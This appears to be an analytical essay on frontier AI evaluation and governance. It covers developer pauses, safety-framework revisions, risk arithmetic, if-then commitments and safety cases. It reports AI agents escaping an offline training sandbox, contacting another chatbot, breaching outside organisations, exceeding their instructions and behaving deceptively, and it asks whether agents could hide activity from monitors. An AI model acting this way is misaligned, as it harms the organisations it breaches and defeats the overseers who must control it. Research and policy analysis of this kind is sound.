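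Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that by November it had also stopped running many tests that give models internet access. These incidents therefore led, at first, to less testing of some dangerous skills. Testing less may be a sensible way to contain the models, but a developer can then know less about a model's abilities just after getting a reason to worry about them.

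### The September pause

In September an OpenAI agent in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which they used tools. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the pause lasted 11 days.

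During the pause, OpenAI set its own AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. Those systems were still connected to the internet through services for tasks such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI repaired the software, tightened its network rules and decided to train its frontier models without internet access for the time being, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI said the agents had found no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

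These repairs are evidence that the pause accomplished something. But training resumed on 1 October and OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

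Engineers could fix much of what caused this pause by closing the gaps in the network and checking the work. A company can't make similar repairs after a high score on a biological weapons test, because the knowledge is part of the model. It has to add safeguards and decide whether they are good enough, or withhold the model until they are. A short pause after a break-out is therefore a poor guide to how long a company would wait after an alarming capability result.

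### What the frameworks commit companies to

A safety framework is supposed to set out in advance what a developer will do when a test finds danger. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have promised far more by adopting what other companies' frameworks already contained.

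The wording was especially loose on important steps such as halting development, where most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". It was often unclear who made the final decision. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry as each company uses the others to justify its own risks.

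Low scores are partly expected because the ratings compare a young industry with practices that other industries took decades to develop. The SaferAI team also scored the companies' written frameworks, and a company may act more carefully than its framework requires. The ratings are therefore a better measure of how well an outsider could predict or challenge a company's decisions than of how safe the company is.

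Some companies have since published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Promises that change quietly

Frameworks bind a company even less if it can weaken them without readers noticing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens by tracing 710 commitments from one framework version to the next, across 12 pairs of versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected the commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequence, who had to act, or what the company would disclose.

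Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that a commitment had changed and in which direction. About 36 per cent of material changes were clear from these accounts, 34 per cent were partly clear, and 30 per cent were left out. The study's strict measure counts the last two groups as silent, or 64 per cent of changes, while the lenient measure counts only the 30 per cent that were left out.

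Of the changes Zhu traced, 75 per cent weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. These figures don't prove that companies hid bad news deliberately, since the people who write a summary may leave out changes they consider minor.

The coding leaves room for doubt. Under the rules, a commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counted as weaker, which raises the 75 per cent. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, although the company's own frameworks were among those under study. Zhu, who designed the rules and had a hypothesis to test, reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, and nobody else coded the entries independently. Repeated runs of the same model mostly gave the same results, which shows consistency but not accuracy. Zhu has published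 the data, so other researchers can check the judgements.

Developers can make revisions visible simply by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every change. Anthropic has done this for each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Several companies also changed a framework's text while keeping the same web address or version number, so two readers could have different documents with the same name.

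### Anthropic's changed pledge

In the best-known weakening of a framework, Anthropic publicly dropped a promise, in place since 2023, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its next models. The change came in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company said it would instead publish roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

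Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone while rivals raced ahead. METR's original 2023 proposal also allowed a developer to continue in such a race, but only as a last resort.

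Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's framework for its detail and its commitment to third-party audits, but urged the company to reverse the change.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable for one company but fails as a rule for the industry. If each developer pauses only when it is clearly ahead, none will pause in a close race, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. But Anthropic might have broken its old promise under pressure anyway, and a weaker promise that a company will keep may be more useful to outsiders than a strong one they can't rely on.

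Six months later, Anthropic paused part of its training after its models had breached other organisations, which showed that the company could still stop without the pledge. But removing the pledge made it harder for others to predict when it would stop, which matters to a rival deciding whether to stop too.

### When a result changed a decision

The documented responses differ in what prompted them and in how much they cost the developer.

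| What prompted the response | Kind of evidence | What the developer did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hacking ability | Capability evidence | Paused some internal work, then restricted access | Released in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its instructions | Internal behaviour tests | Cancelled the release | Replacement released about seven weeks later |
| GPT-6.2's weaker jailbreak resistance | Safeguard tests | Changed what the models refuse | Released in November |
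| Hugging Face attack, with the evidence about Astra | Incident and capability evidence | Paused some training for two weeks and held the largest run for longer | Training resumed in August |
| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations | Incidents during tests | Halted some evaluations and training for several weeks | Tighter controls on tests |
| OpenAI agent's escape in September | Incident during training | Stopped training its best models for 11 days | Resumed without internet access |

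In all six cases, the developer had either produced the evidence itself or faced an incident it could not plausibly deny, so it did not have to accept an outsider's interpretation of a score. Most of the findings in the Belfer study put no such pressure on companies, which could leave them unanswered.

Several of the problems also had identifiable victims or unhappy customers. Hugging Face could complain about a break-in, and a business could cancel its contract if an agent ignored its instructions. When a test suggests that a model might one day help with a biological attack, nobody has a similar reason to complain or cancel.

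The developers could also complete each response and then carry on. They patched a network, retrained a model or sold its most dangerous functions to fewer people. None permanently gave up a capability. None of the six decisions is known to have depended on a pass mark set by an outsider, or on a test that rival developers had also taken. Astra's Critical threshold came closest, because OpenAI had written it down beforehand.

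Developers may find outside results harder to ignore in future. In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of its internal models, though Mother Jones reported that OpenAI could withhold information and choose which staff some of them spoke to. These commitments would be tested harder if an outside evaluator found that a profitable model had crossed a published danger line and that the available safeguards were inadequate, while competitors were about to release equally capable models. No developer is publicly known to have faced that combination and held its model back.

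## How much could wide adoption reduce the risk of catastrophe?

Wide adoption would reduce the risk of catastrophe by less than the number of participating companies suggests, because coverage is only one of the four steps between a test and a safer world. A rough estimate multiplies them:

share of risk averted = C × D × R × M

C is the share of catastrophic risk that comes from covered developers, and D is the chance that the test detects a danger at one of them. R is the chance that a detected danger leads to a response, and M is the share of the harm that the response prevents.

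Nobody knows the real values, so the table uses invented ones.

| Scenario | C | D | R | M | Risk averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 16.8% |
| Every developer joins | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 21% |
| Responses work better | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 21.6% |
| Tests detect more | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 25.2% |
| Developers nearly always respond | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 30.2% |
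| Every developer joins and nearly always responds | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 37.8% |

In this example, getting every developer to join adds about four percentage points to the share averted, while making a response nearly certain adds about 13. A 10 per cent increase in any factor has the same effect on the result, so the lowest factor offers the largest possible gain. C can grow by only a quarter, whereas R can almost double. If C were 0.2, adoption would be the bottleneck, because full coverage would raise the share averted from 4 to 21 per cent.

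Depth of adoption also matters, because a company that runs the test in private counts towards C but may be no more likely than before to respond to a bad result. The Belfer Center's figure of 14 per cent does not measure R, because it counts only the responses that companies made public.

### Why the true figure could be higher or lower

A harsher response can make detection less likely, though the formula treats the two as separate. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, describes this problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it found that a model had crossed the next threshold. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

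Suppose a strict rule raises R from 0.5 to 0.9 but makes a company so reluctant to find danger that D falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The share averted is then about 20 per cent, instead of the 30 per cent it would be if D had stayed at 0.6. If D falls to one-third, the strict rule averts no more than if R and D had not changed. An outside judge who loses nothing by reporting a bad result would have less reason to avoid finding danger.

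A shared test can also fail for every developer at once. Suppose five developers' models share a hidden danger, and each developer's own test has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. If the tests fail independently and the companies share warnings, the chance that at least one test finds the danger is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent. If all five use the same test, with the same blind spots, the chance stays at 60 per cent. The real gap is smaller because tests by different teams have many weaknesses in common, but it is still a good reason for companies to keep their own tests alongside a shared one.

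Passing a test may make people less careful. With the starting values, 83.2 per cent of the risk remains. If developers relaxed their safeguards after good results, and this raised the remaining risk by a tenth, the net reduction would be 8.5 per cent instead of 16.8. If it raised the remaining risk by slightly more than a fifth, the scheme would increase the overall risk.

The formula omits two effects that rivals outside the scheme could have. They could increase the risk by taking customers and staff from a company that pauses, or reduce it, for example by fixing a weakness in their own models after a covered developer announces it.

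### Holdouts and open-weight models

If nine of ten frontier developers adopt a test and the tenth accounts for 40 per cent of the risk, C is 0.6 rather than 0.9. The holdout could easily be riskier than average because companies with weak safeguards have the most to lose by joining, as in the tipping model.

A single holdout matters more for deliberate misuse than for accidents. As the jailbreak results suggested, an attacker can switch to the one poorly guarded model, which may take little time to find. With accidents, each developer adds its own risk. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 9.6 per cent. If nine of them halve their own risk, it falls to about 5.4 per cent. Adoption by most developers could therefore help a good deal against loss of control while doing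 little against deliberate misuse.

Open-weight models make misuse even harder to prevent. If they match the frontier after about four months, strong safeguards on closed models delay the spread of a dangerous skill by only that long, unless open-weight developers also hold back. The usefulness of this delay depends on how fast defenders can work. In cybersecurity, they can repair a lot of software in four months. If preparing for engineered pandemics took two years, the delay would cover only a sixth of that time.

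In Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky discusses the obvious remedy, a rule against publishing the weights of any model with a specified dangerous capability. He doesn't endorse it for every case. Open models have large benefits, and he thinks some risks might justify tighter security at a closed developer but not a ban on open release. He also expects any given capability to become cheaper over time, which brings in more developers. C would then fall each year unless the scheme kept recruiting them.

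### Harm before release

A test at release comes too late to prevent harm that occurs during training or internal use. If a third of the risk at covered developers arises before release, a release test covers about 53 per cent of all risk instead of 80, and the share averted drops from 16.8 to 11.2 per cent.

OpenAI ran into this problem with a model trained to work on long tasks. According to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff using the model internally saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. Internal use served as a test, but one in which the model could do real damage. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an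 era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

The law covers this period only partly. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework applies its risk process to models released to outsiders, but to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

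OpenAI now voluntarily goes further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. A shared standard could require every developer to hold reviews at the same stages. Shared test scores would be harder to arrange, because a model changes throughout training and each company builds its own research systems.

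### Commitments that ask little until danger appears

Conditional commitments are probably the best argument for tests because, as ARC Evals expected in 2023, people can accept them without agreeing on how near the danger is. Under these "if-then commitments", as Karnofsky calls them, a developer whose model has capability X must delay it until protections Y are in place.

His main example is a model that can advise a would-be attacker on chemical or biological weapons. The attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model reaches the danger threshold if its advice gives that person a substantial chance, such as more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where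 terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release or keep the model.

Nobody can run the experiment that would measure this directly, so developers rely on easier tests, such as the biology questions described earlier. Karnofsky also suggests a safety margin, so that the protections are required when a model gets close to the threshold.

In 2024 Karnofsky thought that formal standards and outside audits might get more attention within one to two years, and that the first regulations based on tested commitments might be possible in about two. Governments have roughly kept to that timetable for paperwork and audits but not for common tests. He also wrote that voluntary commitments alone would probably not keep risks low, so this partial progress matters for his argument.

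Some evidence suggests that the commitments changed what a company did. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons if the company had no safety framework. Making them harder to jailbreak involved many departments, including people who ran the servers, handled customers' complaints about blocked requests and dealt with partners selling the models on other platforms. A published goal with support from senior leaders made it easier to get these busy people to cooperate. Karnofsky helped to design the framework, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. But his account is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5, and a commitment could plausibly work this way even if the company could later abandon it.

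The commitments worked less well when the evidence was unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its AI helping with weapons was low. Nine months later, after considerable work, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it. The original plan assumed there would be a threshold that came early enough to prevent serious harm but was clear enough to persuade governments. A company that pauses in the grey zone loses revenue but cannot convince others to stop, and Karnofsky thinks some rivals would treat its pause as an opportunity.

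This is a good argument against relying on unilateral pauses, and Karnofsky says causing them was never a core goal. Others had understood the policy differently. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment and telling him to hold the company to it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

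### Evidence that governments and rivals can use

Tests may also reduce risk indirectly, by persuading governments to act. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues make part of this case in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), arguing that results from outside evaluators can help governments anticipate new dangers and give the public better grounds for trusting a company. They propose three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level can only question the model and read its output, while those at the highest can also examine its internal workings, retrain it, and see comprehensive information about how the company built it. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce missed dangers and false alarms, though it also creates more opportunities for leaks.

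Test results are less certain to change anyone's mind. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a model's skill at automating AI research worries only people who already believe in existential risk from AI. Daniel Eth replied that such results can also persuade people who aren't yet worried. Both may be right about different audiences. A working cyberattack is alarming even to people with no theory of AI risk, while a high score on AI research matters only to someone who thinks faster research could get out of control.

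A shared test could also help developers check whether their rivals are keeping an agreement to slow down. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring companies to show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited its own training pause, a costly decision it made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic had separately delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. Without a common measure, neither company can easily tell how much the other has slowed down.

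OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next, so lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they have better ways to monitor AI behaviour.

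Developers can measure perplexity during training, so a limit could apply long before release. But OpenAI measures it on its own private code, so outsiders can't check its figures, and other companies use different text. A neutral body could solve both problems by testing every company's model on the same secret text and scoring the result per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently. This test would still miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness. A company could therefore obey a perplexity limit and keep building more dangerous models, so the limit would need to be combined with other capability tests.

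### Who has to prove what

The most serious objection to testing is that it puts the burden of proof on evaluators rather than developers. *Shifting the burden of proof* criticises an approach in which evaluators look for evidence that a model is dangerous and, if they find none, everyone assumes it is safe. The essay argues that the developer should have to provide evidence of safety instead.

A good test result can't rule out a danger. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a model that handled a million similar tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. Karnofsky himself thinks it will probably never be possible to completely rule out dangerous capabilities in a model.

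The value of D in the formula depends on where the burden of proof lies. Suppose that when a model is dangerous, tests show this clearly 60 per cent of the time, give an unclear result 30 per cent of the time and wrongly suggest safety 10 per cent of the time. If developers can release a model after an unclear result, D is 0.6. If they must wait, D is in effect 0.9, and the share averted rises from 16.8 to 25.2 per cent without any improvement in the tests. However, harmless models with unclear results must wait too, which is a serious drawback if half of all harmless models get such results.

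Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI consider testing harmful. They argue that evaluators do free work for the companies, depend on them for access and often used to work for them, so the evaluators' involvement makes a dangerous race look responsible. They think tests would matter only under a law against building dangerous systems, and that money spent on tests would be better spent campaigning for that law.

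*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies have already passed the thresholds that careful people would have set. Its example is a hypothetical commitment from 2020 to pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, so the essay concludes that companies should now pause as if they had made the commitment. These thresholds may have been badly chosen, because a model can deceive someone in a test without being able to cause a catastrophe. But a company could make that objection to any threshold its model reaches, so the objection is convincing only if someone other than the company decides whether to move the threshold.

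Defenders of testing can also reply that regulators need working tests before they can enforce a strict law. In the United States, a 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could sell it if the government didn't object in time. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to get the government's explicit approval and to prove that the drug worked. By then, officials had decades of experience in judging drug companies' evidence.

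The comparison supports building expertise early, but also the critics' point that regulators acted decisively only after people had been badly hurt. Karnofsky's experience suggests that progress without a disaster may stay limited. He finds policymakers much more willing to require what companies already do than anything that might slow the industry. Voluntary testing is therefore a useful route to compulsory testing, but it is much less clear that it could lead to a compulsory halt.

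It is hard to establish whether evaluators take effort away from stronger laws, because the same people might otherwise have campaigned for a ban or taken ordinary research jobs. Evaluators have also given lawmakers something specific to require, such as the outside evaluations in the EU's code of practice. The concern about legitimacy is easier to address, because an evaluator can refuse to let a company describe limited testing as proof of safety and insist on the right to publish.

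### Safety cases

A safety case moves the burden of proof to the developer while still using tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them.

For a model with some knowledge of biology, the main claim might be that releasing it through the company's own website won't materially help a novice make a weapon. The developer could cite a trial like the 200-volunteer one described earlier to argue that the model lacks the skill to help. If the model has that skill, the developer would have to show evidence from jailbreak tests and security audits that safeguards stop users from drawing on it and that thieves can't steal the model. A reviewer could then object to a particular step, for instance because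 the trial used an older model. A good test score would no longer be enough if the rest of the argument was weak.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be far better than current practice. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases in its own reviews. OpenAI calls fully rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complications that aircraft and nuclear plants don't have.

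A long safety case can also be weaker than it looks. If it depends on ten independent claims and the reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. The developer writes the case and wants approval, so the case may leave out a danger that nobody thought to ask about. Common tests would help by giving reviewers some evidence that the developer did not choose.

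Anthropic moved in nearly the opposite direction in 2026. Its new risk reports describe how dangerous its models are but don't have to conclude that the models meet a standard. Karnofsky thinks this makes honesty easier, since a worrying conclusion no longer triggers an unreasonable penalty. He is probably right about a company that judges itself. But a report with no required conclusion doesn't shift the burden of proof that the critics described, because the developer can admit to serious risk and continue. If an independent regulator made the final decision, the developer could report its doubts in a safety case without also having to decide what consequences should follow.

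### Disagreements about facts and about responsibility

Researchers could investigate some of these factual disputes by studying how often tests miss a known skill, how quickly open-weight models catch up, whether developers act on private warnings, and whether rivals speed up when one company pauses. Better evidence would change the estimates of C, D, R and M, and might bring people with very different fears closer to agreement.

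Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the size of the risk. Suppose two people both think that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. One considers the catastrophe 100 times as bad as delaying the model, so they would delay it only if the chance were above 1 in 100, and would let this model go ahead. The other considers the catastrophe 10,000 times as bad, so they would delay the model at any chance above 1 in 10,000. No test can show which ratio is right, or whether people who never agreed to the risk should count for more than the customers who want the model.

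Karnofsky's position mixes the two kinds of disagreement. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain" because he thinks expensive demands will provoke a backlash and make companies follow the letter of a rule instead of its purpose. This is a prediction about politics that could be wrong, although his goal sounds like a judgement about values. He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, and that the case might be different if the public strongly supported treating AI like nuclear power.

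Companies can supply much of the factual evidence, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. OpenAI's leaders partly accept this. They say society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence, although InfoCom notes that their proposal leaves open what role governments would have in making or enforcing that decision.
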